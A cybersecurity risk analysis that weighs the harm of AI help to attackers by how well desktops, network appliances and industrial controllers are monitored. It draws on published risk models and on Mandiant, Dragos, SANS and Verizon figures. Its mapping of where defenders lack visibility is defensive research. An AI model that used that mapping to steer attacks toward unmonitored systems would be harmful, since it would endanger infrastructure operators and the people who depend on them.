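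With these stop probabilities, monitoring can change the expected harm by a factor of at most 2.25, so any larger difference in consequences outweighs it. If the controllers are as poorly monitored as the appliances, the two effects multiply, and the expected harm from the help is 22.5 times what it is on desktops.

Ten is an arbitrary figure, and the real one varies enormously from one controller to another. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines an attack causing $100 billion in economic damage. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The calculation should include losses of that size, because a rare catastrophe can make up much of the average, but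 it should not assume that every additional success on a controller causes one. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to follow this pattern, and concede that their experts would have found the extremes hard to estimate.

### Requests that name no target

Many requests don't reveal the target. For these, the expected harm is an average over the possible targets, weighted by how likely people who misuse the help are to attack each one. If 70% of their attempts go to desktops and 30% to appliances, the help in the original example adds 55 successes per 1,000 attempts (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90). With the proportions swapped, it adds 75.

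The weights have to come from attackers' behaviour rather than the number of devices in use. An organisation may own a thousand desktops and two VPN gateways, but an intruder might try the gateways first. The wording of the request can also shift the weights, since some code runs on desktops but not on controllers.

AI help may change the weights too, by changing which attacks are worth making. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of how attacking and defending strategies spread, an attack on a defended target pays only if

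benefit × (1 − chance that the defender detects and blocks it) > cost

Suppose an attack costs half of what a success brings in. It is then profitable only where the stop probability is below 50%, so the appliances are worth attacking but the desktops aren't. If AI halves the cost, the limit rises to 75% and the desktops become worth attacking too. Cheaper attacks could therefore lead some attackers to go after monitored targets they used to leave alone. This reasoning assumes that attackers know roughly how well a target is monitored and choose accordingly, which would have to be established with evidence.

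The total number of attempts may also rise, but the formula holds N fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the uplift from a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It adds extra attempts as a fraction of the existing volume and gives them their own success rate. For the most demanding intrusions, that rate is lower than existing attackers' because AI draws in less skilled people, most of whom fail.

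The newcomers still add harm. If they make 500 further attempts and 5% of those reach the point of harm, the average share falls from 10% to about 8.3%, but there are 25 more dangerous attempts. Defenders would let through about 10 of those 25 if the targets were desktops, and 22 or 23 if they were appliances. A developer who watched only the average success rate would wrongly conclude that the risk was falling.

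### How published risk models estimate their inputs

SaferAI's risk models come closest to the formula here. Murray and colleagues built nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To get the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps based on MITRE ATT&CK and estimate the chance of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the one before.

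The first step is to estimate a baseline without useful AI from past incidents, published statistics and expert review. For ransomware against smaller companies, the estimate starts with about 700 criminal affiliates who rent ransomware from larger gangs. Narrowing these by group size, choice of victim and method leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

They had three competing figures for the attempts each group makes per year: 150 based on a group's working capacity, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a team motivated. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the number of groups by the attempts per group gives 2,000 attempts a year using the central estimates, 75 using the lowest, and 20,000 using the highest. The two estimates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, but the uncertainty about N alone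 could still far exceed the 2.25-fold difference that monitoring makes in the worked example.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons at a workshop and then revised their answers. This took so much work that Murray and colleagues used human estimates for only one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different kinds of expert.

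In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Murray and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to get a distribution of yearly losses. With the AI models of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The falls in the other two may be partly artificial, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the results are also out of date as a description of present risk.

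Google DeepMind measures how much work and money an attack takes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI misuse and on Mandiant's records of real attacks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts also estimated the days of work and direct spending that each phase of thirteen historic attacks would take to repeat without AI. Any phase that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck.

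On average, preparing the tools accounted for about 36% of an attack's cost, and installation, the phase in which intruders secure lasting access, accounted for about 3%. This suggests that help with this phase would save attackers little money, although the averages cover only a few famous attacks and don't separate well-monitored targets from poorly monitored ones.

Cost savings mainly affect how many attacks people attempt, but the formula also includes the probability that an attempt succeeds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), SaferAI's companion paper on method, argues that likelihoods can identify bottlenecks as well as costs can, and may suit a wider range of risks. It also makes a good case for using numbers. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nobody observes one, its makers know that something needs correcting, whereas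 a prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to prove wrong.

Human uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI, could in principle be used to estimate the change in the share of attempts that succeed. In the RAND study *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and Sperisen recommend concentrating these studies on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled studies would provide better evidence than expert opinion, but point out that nobody can realistically run one with a state's best hackers attacking espionage targets.

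Some theoretical work uses no real data. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates how much defence is enough when attackers respond to it. The paper assumes that a successful attack is worth 4 units to the attacker and a loss of 8 to the defender, and describes its parameters as illustrative. Such work, like the invented example here, can show whether an argument is internally consistent, but not how large an effect is.

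### Whether they include the defender's detection

Murray and colleagues include detection in the estimated chance that an attacker completes each step, rather than giving it a separate number. For example, the estimated chance of moving between machines is lower if a security team would catch many intruders doing so. In several of the risk models, they leave out ATT&CK's separate category for evading defences, or set its success to 100%, so that detection doesn't lower the attacker's estimated chance of success twice.

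They also fix the target's general level of defence in advance, using a published maturity scale. Smaller companies are mostly at the lowest level, and large ones are one level higher. This allows a comparison between the two ransomware models, in which the number of attackers rose noticeably for smaller companies but barely for large ones. The comparison is weak evidence about monitoring, because large companies also have more money and more machines, and only the smaller-company estimates came from human experts.

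These risk models assume that defenders don't react to AI. Murray and colleagues left out new or improved defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that defenders would improve their defences if attacks were costing them too much. One of the modellers agreed, and said that treating all the parameters as independent is a limiting assumption. The objection is most serious for appliances and controllers. If a wave of attacks led manufacturers to add proper logging, estimates based on today's low probabilities of stopping an attack would overstate the later harm.

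Rodriguez and colleagues count avoiding detection as part of the effort an attack requires, and it is one of the skills on which they test AI models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, solved 40% of challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, but only about 6% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. That model is now far behind the best, so the gap may no longer exist. If it did persist, AI would mostly help attackers with operational security, which matters more on well-monitored desktops. Rodriguez and colleagues don't estimate how often a real security team would stop the attack.

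*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) goes further towards making detection explicit. It proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. The suggested inputs include defenders' response times and measures of how well their defences work. The paper also calls for a realistic estimate of how likely organisations are to apply a defence properly.

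SaferAI's risk models could be adapted to compare a desktop with a gateway. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by another factor for the chance that attackers get past an AI model's safeguards, and a stop probability for each class of device could be added in the same way. Someone would first have to remove detection from every step where the experts had included it. Otherwise the calculation would count detection twice and make monitored targets look safer than they are.

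## Rating the monitoring of desktops, network appliances and industrial controllers

The worked example assumed that defenders stop 60% of dangerous attempts on desktops and 10% on network appliances. Real values would have to come from evidence on the three tests of monitoring maturity: whether anything records an attack, whether anyone recognises it, and whether anyone acts in time. Most published figures measure these things only indirectly. Incident responders count break-ins, survey researchers count organisations, and penetration testers count exercises. Nearly all of them work for companies that sell security products, services or training. Their figures can still support a rough ranking of the three types of system, but they support the rating of controllers much better than that of desktops.

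### Mandiant's record of break-ins

Mandiant's consultants spent more than 500,000 hours investigating break-ins in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the median dwell time in those cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

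The increase from 11 to 14 days is weak evidence that monitoring got worse. Mandiant thinks it likely reflects the number of these long cases, and a median can rise when the mix of cases changes even if every security team performs as well as before. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Over the same period, the share of investigations in which organisations found the first evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Outsiders gave the first warning in 34% of cases and the attackers in 14%.

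That 52% doesn't measure the chance that defenders notice an attack, because Mandiant only investigates an intrusion after somebody has noticed it. The total therefore leaves out intrusions that nobody ever found, which makes defenders look better than they are. It probably also leaves out most attacks that EDR blocked or that the owner's staff dealt with in an hour, because few organisations would hire consultants for them, and this makes defenders look worse than they are. The figures don't show which effect is larger.

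The ransomware cases are better evidence of whether anyone acted in time. In 44% of them, the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker. A ransom demand usually arrives after the damage is done, so monitoring had probably failed in those cases. Victims discovered the attack themselves in another 41%, but some of those discoveries may also have come too late, for example if staff arrived at work to find their files encrypted.

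Defenders also have less time than they used to. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which does the damage. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group still needs time to act after the hand-off, so defenders have longer than 22 seconds to prevent harm. But a security team can no longer assume that a minor-looking infection will stay minor until the next morning, and Mandiant advises treating routine malware alerts as high priority.

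### Desktops

A direct rating of desktop monitoring would require the share of machines that run EDR, the share of realistic simulated attacks that raise an alert, and the share of alerts that somebody handles in time. Mandiant's figures include none of these, because they count investigations rather than machines and combine all types of system. Any rating of desktops based on them must therefore be tentative.

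The case for giving desktops a good rating is strongest on recording, because they can run EDR. Mandiant advises organisations to extend their monitoring to edge devices, virtualisation systems and login services, which are beyond the reach of EDR, so it evidently regards ordinary computers as the best-covered part of a network. It also recommends checking regularly that important systems are producing the telemetry their owners expect, which suggests that some are not.

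Recognizing a threat is harder, as the North Korean cases show. A fraudulent employee has a real account and reason to be on the network, and probably uses the same kind of computer as everyone else. EDR may record everything such a person does without any of it looking hostile. The median dwell time of 122 days is the same as for espionage, but the reason may be different. Spies often stay on devices that record little, while a fraudulent employee may be working on a well-monitored computer. Good telemetry therefore doesn't guarantee a short dwell time.

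Whether anyone acts on an alert in time depends more on the organisation than on the desktop. The US federal agency and Capita both had software that raised an alert, but neither stopped the attack. A security team that works 40 hours a week is on duty for about 24% of the week, so it will usually be off duty during an attack that starts at a random time and takes only an hour or two.

Because of these differences, "protected by EDR" covers a wide range of detection rates. Suppose EDR detects 80% of attacks on the machines where it runs, and attackers choose desktops at random. The three hypothetical offices below could all truthfully say that they use EDR.

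| Office | Desktops running EDR | Attacks noticed | Acted on in time once noticed | Stop probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed day and night | 100% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Staffed in working hours | 100% | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Staffed in working hours, with EDR on half the machines | 50% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The best of these offices monitors its desktops as well as in the earlier example, and the worst monitors them no better than the appliances are monitored. If most real offices were like the worst one, the argument for answering requests about desktops more freely would no longer hold.

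A virtual desktop with excellent telemetry can also depend on a system that has very little. Many organisations run several virtual computers on one physical machine, using software called a hypervisor to control them. Mandiant notes that hypervisors often have proprietary operating systems that standard EDR can't run on.

### Network appliances

The evidence on recording is more direct for appliances. Mandiant says that some attackers stay undetected for longer, often by keeping their access on edge devices that typically lack standard telemetry. Intrusions involving one backdoor installed on such devices went undetected for an average of 393 days.

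Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the surviving logs would cover less than a quarter of such an intrusion. The median espionage case lasted 122 days, so at least half of those intrusions also outlasted a 90-day log. An organisation that can't establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

The 393 days is an average for a single backdoor, and a few very long cases can raise an average considerably, so it does not establish the typical dwell time on an appliance. The intruders' skill may explain part of the figure, since people who can stay on a gateway for a year might also stay on a desktop for a long time. They may also have moved on to other machines, in which case monitoring elsewhere on the network failed to detect them too. A cleaner test would compare how long the same intruders stay on appliances and on desktops.

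Appliances can also do badly on the last test, even when somebody responds promptly. Kutscher reports that malware on these devices routinely survives a restart and the standard steps for removing an intruder. Staff may therefore find the intrusion, clean up and close the case while the intruder still has access. With so few traces on the device, they may also struggle to check whether the clean-up worked.

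The owner controls much of this. Mandiant recommends sending appliance logs to central storage immediately, so that they survive if an intruder takes over the device, and keeping them for well over 90 days. It also recommends an automatic alert when logs unexpectedly stop arriving, and analysis of the network traffic around devices that can't run EDR. A gateway whose owner follows this advice could do well on recording and reasonably well on recognition. Manufacturers can't achieve this alone by following the NCSC's guidance, because the customer has to collect and read the logs.

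Replacing unsupported equipment improves monitoring only if the new device records more than the old one, or if the owner starts collecting its logs. CISA's guidance on end-of-support edge devices is mainly about reducing the ways attackers can get in, which affects hardness and exposure rather than monitoring. Some owners don't know which devices need replacing. According to Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, fewer than 5% of the company's service reports on industrial sites in 2025 could identify unsupported equipment.

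Gateways into industrial plants seem to be no better monitored. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 industrial security professionals by the training company SANS. At most 13% had fully implemented the recording of remote sessions, which would show what somebody did after logging in. Organisations can hardly monitor connection points they don't know about, and about 31% had no formal central list of the points where outsiders can connect to their plants.

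### Dragos's estimates for industrial networks

The most quoted figure on controller monitoring comes from Dragos, which estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Dragos gives no method for the estimate in its review of the 2026 threat landscape. It also sells OT monitoring, so it benefits if operators believe they lack it.

CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026) reported that fewer than 10% of networks have "any security monitoring", which is a much stronger claim than that fewer than 10% have "meaningful" monitoring. A plant with a few logs that nobody reads has some monitoring, but hardly a meaningful amount. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), a web page promoting its annual report, puts the share of OT networks with visibility at 30%. Perhaps "visibility" is a looser standard. The figure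 may also be an error, because 30% is the share of Dragos's investigations that began with unexplained operational problems. Either way, the company's own publications differ by a factor of three, so the 10% is best treated as an informed guess.

The other 30% figure comes from actual cases. In 2025, malware prompted 23% of Dragos's incident response cases and ransomware another 23%, while unexplained problems such as inconsistent readings and hardware failures prompted 30%. Some of those problems may have been ordinary faults, so the figure doesn't mean that staff notice 30% of attacks by watching the machinery, but it does show how much operators rely on people noticing trouble in the physical process.

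Noticing something odd doesn't always lead to a cybersecurity investigation either. Dragos found that 82% of operators had no clear criteria for deciding when an operational anomaly should trigger one. An engineer who sees a pump running too fast might reasonably replace a sensor without checking for an intrusion.

A US utility faced a similar problem after a break-in in May 2025. The attackers entered through an internet-facing system, stole login details and used them to move further into the network. The utility knew about the break-in and had experts working on it, but they couldn't establish whether the attackers had moved towards the industrial systems, which was the most important question for the safety of its operations. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that the neighbouring networks had too little telemetry to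 answer it.

### What the 56% and 46% figures count

Dragos also tests its customers' defences, and two of its percentages need some untangling because it describes them in different ways.

*Launched* (2026), Dragos' post announcing its annual report, says that in 56% of penetration tests, testers misused legitimate administration tools without triggering an alert. Dragos' post on lessons from the field gives the figure the same meaning. But its promotional page uses 56% for organisations that "cannot see below" the boundary between office and plant, and a set of slides for manufacturers (Dragos, 2026) uses it for those with no visibility of their operational technology (OT) at all. The penetration-test meaning is more believable because another slide in the same set labels the 56% as gaps in detecting the use of built-in tools, which agrees with the two posts.

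On this reading, defenders failed to recognise one kind of activity in 56% of tests. That activity is hard to recognise because administrators use the same tools for routine work. In the other 44% of tests, defenders presumably noticed something. That is a respectable result for industrial networks, although organisations that pay for penetration tests are probably better prepared than most. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, was gloomier. According to CSO Online, he told reporters that 90% of the operators Dragos works with still can't detect the techniques that took down part of Ukraine's power grid a decade ago. Those techniques target industrial equipment, so an operator could fail to recognise them and still notice misuse of a Windows tool.

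Dragos has published its 46% figure for network monitoring with opposite meanings. It wrote in its launch post that only 46% of assessments found adequate monitoring, but in its post on lessons from the field it reported substantial deficiencies in 46% of architecture reviews. The slides for manufacturers support the second version, because the 46% bar in their chart of results from all engagements is labeled "OT Visibility Gaps". The figure is therefore most likely the share of assessments that found inadequate monitoring.

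The mix-up changes the share of inadequate networks by only eight percentage points, since it would be 54% on one reading and 46% on the other. The remaining 54% of reviews may still have found smaller gaps. The 46% figure doesn't contradict the estimate that more than 90% of networks lack meaningful monitoring, because architecture reviews cover only organisations that decided to buy one.

According to the slides, the operator had switched on a standard Windows log of administrative commands in only 5% of engagements. Many OT computers run Windows and can keep this log, so when they don't, the cause is largely configuration, whereas controllers often fail to record activity because their hardware is limited.

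### What industrial operators report

Christopher found in the SANS survey that 49% of respondents had detection designed for industrial systems. Only 26% of that group, or about 13% of all respondents, called it highly effective.

Christopher also asked how far this detection reached at each level of the Purdue model, a common way to layer an industrial network, with the physical process at the bottom and the business network towards the top.

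| Part of the network | Full coverage by industrial detection |
|---|---|
| Business network (Level 4) | 28% |
| Site operations (Level 3) | 20% |
| Supervisory control, such as operators' screens (Level 2) | 10% |
| Controllers and the physical process (Levels 0 and 1) | About 6% |
| Field and remote sites | About 8% |

Coverage shrinks steadily toward the controllers, where almost half of respondents had none and another fifth didn't know. The question was about industrial detection, so the business network's 28% doesn't estimate how many office desktops have EDR. Dragos' *The Vital Role of xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026) describes the same pattern, with security tools often installed only at the boundary between office and plant. Such tools might detect an intruder entering the industrial network but would miss what the intruder then did to a controller.

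The survey's figures on response are more encouraging. Respondents detected 49% of incidents within 24 hours, but 17% went undetected for more than a month, and for 13% the respondent didn't know how long detection had taken. They contained 65% of incidents within a day of detection. Only 22% of the 330 respondents reported an incident, so these percentages rest on roughly 73 answers. They also leave out incidents that were never found, so the true times are probably longer.

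Dragos, however, saw 88% of organisations struggle with detection and 94% with containment in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imaginary attack. Designers usually make such exercises difficult, and "struggled" could mean anything from a delay to complete failure. The SANS respondents were describing real incidents, many of which may have been easy to handle. The two results are compatible if operators cope with common malware but do badly against a determined attack on the industrial process.

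Newer results have superseded the more optimistic part of the 2025 survey. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) says that a third of organisations in the 2026 edition reported an OT incident, after the largest one-year rise SANS has recorded. The rise could partly mean that operators are looking harder. But *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that detection has also slowed, which better monitoring wouldn't explain unless it was turning up old intrusions. In the same article, only 15% of respondents say they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. Running a plant by hand can limit the harm while staff deal with an attack, so most operators have fairly little time to respond before they lose that protection.

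### How independent the industrial figures are

Dragos and SANS broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. Dragos sponsored the 2025 survey, according to Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025). Lee also teaches for SANS and wrote a comment for the survey report, and Christopher once worked at Dragos. The two sets of figures therefore probably share assumptions about what counts as good monitoring, though these ties don't mean that anyone distorted the answers.

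The samples differ, however. Dragos sees organisations that have had an incident or bought an assessment. The survey reached security professionals, who are more likely to work at organisations with a security programme than at a small waterworks with none. If anything, the survey should therefore overstate coverage, which makes its low figure for controllers more convincing. The sampling also helps explain how 49% of respondents can have industrial detection when Dragos thinks that fewer than 10% of networks do. An operator with detection at one of its ten plants can answer yes to the survey, even though the networks at the other nine may be unmonitored.

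Other surveys give different numbers because they ask different questions. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 68% of critical infrastructure leaders can't see every device connected to their networks. In a 2026 survey by Fortinet, another security vendor, 23% of respondents could see only half of their OT environment, according to Security Magazine. Seeing a device may only mean knowing that it exists. These percentages can't be averaged with Dragos's 10%, but they show that many operators lack a complete list of what they would have to monitor.

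Dragos (2026) offers some evidence that monitoring improves outcomes, which is more valuable than another coverage figure. It announced that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Lee said this proved that mature detection correlates with successful response. The comparison can show only a correlation, because organisations that pay for comprehensive monitoring probably also have more staff, better backups and more practice. The two averages also may not measure the same interval, since the announcement describes the 42 days as dwell time, which would normally exclude containment. If they don't, the real gap is wider than the figures suggest.

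Taken at face value, the difference is large enough to suggest that monitoring helps against ransomware, though five days would be too slow for many other attacks.

### Rules that require monitoring

Regulation could make the ratings out of date, starting with those for the electricity grid. In the United States, a standard called CIP-015 will require grid operators to monitor traffic inside their networks as well as at the edge. CSO Online reports that operators have three years to comply at high-criticality sites and five at medium-criticality ones. In 2026, the standard is therefore not yet a reason to assume that these sites monitor their internal traffic.

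According to the same article, the United States has no comparable requirement for water, oil and gas, or manufacturing. Dragos's white paper lists more rules, including US directives that require continuous OT monitoring at critical pipelines and the European Union's NIS2 law, which covers energy, water, manufacturing and transport. The two accounts conflict on pipelines unless "comparable" refers specifically to monitoring deep inside the network. Dragos also has a commercial reason to present monitoring as a legal duty. Neither account identifies a rule like the grid's for the pump controller at an American waterworks.

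It is less certain than SANS suggests that such rules work. In the 2025 survey, 58% of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory cybersecurity rules, and 72% of organisations investing because of those rules had spent money on logging, monitoring and detection. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. This is consistent with regulation doing little to keep attackers out but a lot to help staff respond.

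The numbers behind it are small, though. If each affected respondent described one incident, about six (8%) involved a risk to safety or reliability, and nine or ten (13%) involved financial loss or data compromise. Moving two or three incidents from one group to the other could remove most of the difference. Regulated operators also tend to be large, and Christopher (2025), in *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report*, observes that smaller and less regulated operators are falling behind. The regulated operators' size and budgets might explain their better outcomes just as well as the rules do.

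### Why an average says little about one site

A rating for a whole class of device can be correct on average but wrong for nearly every member of the class. Suppose that 10% of OT networks have good monitoring and stop 60% of attacks, while the other 90% stop 5%. The average stop probability is 10.5%, which is about a sixth of the true figure for the well-monitored networks and about twice the true figure for the rest.

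The class average is a sensible starting point when nothing else is known about the target, but a few facts should change the estimate substantially. A controller at a large grid control centre with its own security team probably has better monitoring than the average for its class, and one at a small, unregulated site probably has worse. For a gateway, the important fact is whether anyone reads its logs. For a desktop, it is whether anyone is on duty to respond to EDR alerts at night.

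The evidence also doesn't establish whether appliances or controllers are less well monitored. Appliances usually keep at least some logs, but no one works beside them who would notice a problem. Controllers often record less that is useful to investigators, though an operator may see the process change and step in. Both should be rated below desktops in a well-run office, but either could be better monitored than desktops in a badly run one.

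The uncertainty about desktops matters more for the earlier calculation. If the stop probability is 10% on appliances and anywhere from 10% to 60% on desktops, the same AI help adds between 1 and 2.25 times as many successes on appliances as on desktops. These sources provide the weakest evidence on desktop monitoring.

In the ratings below, "good" means most systems of the type probably pass the test, "mixed" means results vary widely between organisations, and "poor" means most of them probably fail. The confidence in brackets is lowest for acting in time, because the result depends on the attack's speed as well as on the defenders. It is highest for the rating of controllers on recording, where Dragos's fieldwork, the SANS survey and the hardware limits that NIST describes all support the same conclusion.

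| System | Recorded | Recognised | Acted on in time | What would change the rating at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office desktop with EDR | Good (moderate) | Mixed (low) | Mixed (low) | Better with staff on duty day and night; worse if alerts go unread |
| Network appliance | Poor (moderate) | Poor (moderate) | Poor (low) | Better if a security team receives its logs, reads them and keeps them for over a year |
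| Industrial controller | Poor (high) | Poor (moderate) | Mixed for slow attacks, poor for fast ones (low) | Better with monitoring inside the plant network and clear rules for investigating anomalies |

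## Whether attackers prefer poorly monitored systems

When a request names no target, the expected harm depends on which systems attackers are likely to attack. If they prefer poorly monitored systems, network appliances and industrial controllers deserve more weight than their numbers alone would justify. Good evidence shows that attackers often target edge devices. Whether they do so because of weak monitoring is harder to establish, since these devices also face the internet, may have unpatched flaws and give access to the rest of the network.

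### Espionage groups and network devices

The most direct claim comes from Kutscher, who says some espionage groups deliberately target VPN gateways, routers and similar devices that typically lack EDR. Mandiant tracks two of these groups as UNC6201 and UNC5807. A third, UNC5221, exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same VPN product within three months.

Investigators can see where an intruder went but not why, so they can only infer that attackers choose poorly monitored systems deliberately. Attackers' behaviour suggests that they do. UNC5807, which spied on telecom companies, kept its most consequential actions to the parts of the network least likely to raise an alarm. Kutscher also reports that attackers in general used to treat network devices mainly as a way in and did most of their work on ordinary computers, but now carry out more of the attack from the network devices themselves.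 An intruder who only wanted an easy entrance would have less reason to stay on those devices.

Google's count of zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available, supports the same conclusion. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days in 2025. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation they attributed to state espionage groups involved edge devices and security appliances. They say that groups linked to China, which used at least ten zero-days, focused on such devices because they are difficult to monitor, so intruders can stay for a long time. This isn't fully independent support for Kutscher, since Google owns Mandiant and both accounts draw on Mandiant's investigations.

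Kutscher also reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The time is measured from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation, so a negative mean indicates that, on average, attackers exploited flaws before patches were released. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch, another 5 days before and a third 14 days after, the mean is −7 days, but an owner who patched quickly could still have avoided the third attack.

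The mean of −7 days covers exploited flaws in general, so it isn't evidence that attackers prefer appliances. It does make monitoring more important, because until a patch exists, an owner can only limit the device's exposure or try to notice the intruder, and noticing is barely possible on a device that records little. The true mean may be even earlier, since the figure depends on when somebody first spotted the exploitation.

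### Network devices in Verizon's breach figures

The telecom company Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers a much broader set of cases, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Its data come from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police forces. Excluding mistakes and insiders' misuse of their access, attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting flaws, up from 20% the year before. Exploited flaws overtook stolen logins, which fell from 22% to 13%, although about three points of that fall came from moving some cases into a new category.

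Network devices were involved in 5% of the breaches where Verizon knew what kind of system was affected, up from 1.5%. The share involving user devices, such as laptops and phones, fell from 8% to just under 5%. Verizon treats the two shares as equal because the difference is within the margin of error.

The previous edition gives 0.3% for network devices, not 1.5%. Verizon has since changed its coding, moving cases of remote access from servers to network devices. The 1.5% appears to be last year's figure recalculated under the new coding. If so, the share slightly more than tripled, whereas comparing it with the published 0.3% would suggest a nearly seventeenfold increase.

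Even after the increase, network devices are a small part of the total. Servers are by far the most common target, followed by people, whom attackers deceive. In Mandiant's cases too, the flaws attackers exploited most often in 2025 were in internet-facing business servers, such as those holding a company's financial records or internal documents. Many servers can run EDR, as the US federal agency's did, so the systems attackers hit most are not the hardest to monitor.

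Edge devices look more prominent in the figures for exploited flaws alone. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that they made up 22% of the targets in Verizon's 2025 report, up from 3%. Web applications still accounted for 42%, according to the security company DomainTools.

### An AI-assisted attack on 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker using commercial AI services broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post from Amazon's cloud business, describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, with low to medium technical skill. The attacker got in through weak logins, and Amazon saw no sign that a flaw in the firewalls had been exploited.

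The attacker used at least two AI services for everything from planning to writing tools. Amazon judges that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The attacker seemed to choose victims opportunistically, without focusing on a particular industry. In several organisations, the attacker got past the firewall, took over the system that manages staff accounts and targeted the backups, possibly in preparation for ransomware.

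The attacker struggled against better-defended targets. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against systems that were patched or closed to outside connections, and described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When the simple approach failed, the attacker tended to move on to another target.

This is strong evidence that easy entry attracts attackers, but weak evidence that poor monitoring does. Patches make a system harder to break into and closed connections make it less exposed, but neither is a form of monitoring. Amazon's account doesn't suggest that the attacker checked whether anyone was watching a firewall before trying to log in. Poor monitoring may still have helped the campaign last more than five weeks. Amazon discovered the campaign after finding the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server, not through alerts from the firewalls, and doesn't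 estimate how many owners had noticed anything.

AI help may also be more useful against poorly monitored targets, even if nobody chooses them for that reason. Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 of the techniques catalogued in MITRE ATT&CK. Most requests concerned well-known techniques, which a median of 55 malicious programs or hacking tools already used. Less than 2.5% concerned techniques used by one such program or none. Verizon concludes that AI was mainly automating techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

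That kind of help should work more often on unmonitored systems. An attacker who tries every kind of system and sticks with whatever works could therefore end up mostly on unmonitored ones. This pattern may already have changed, because much more capable models have appeared since February, and Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

### Weak monitoring or easy entry

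None of these sources compares devices that differ only in how well they are monitored, so the other features that attract attackers to appliances need to be considered one by one.

Exposure is the most obvious explanation. An attacker anywhere can try to log in to a gateway, but usually has to get past something else to reach a desktop. This alone could explain why so many intrusions start at the edge of a network, but it can't easily explain why attackers then use routers and other network devices deeper inside, which they can reach only once they are in.

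Slow patching is a less convincing explanation than it first appears, because Verizon's figures cover every kind of system and so don't establish that appliances are patched worse than the rest. In the 2026 edition, organisations fully fixed only 26% of flaws, down from 38%, and took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw fully after detecting it on their systems, up from 32 days. Verizon counted only flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities by the end of 2025.

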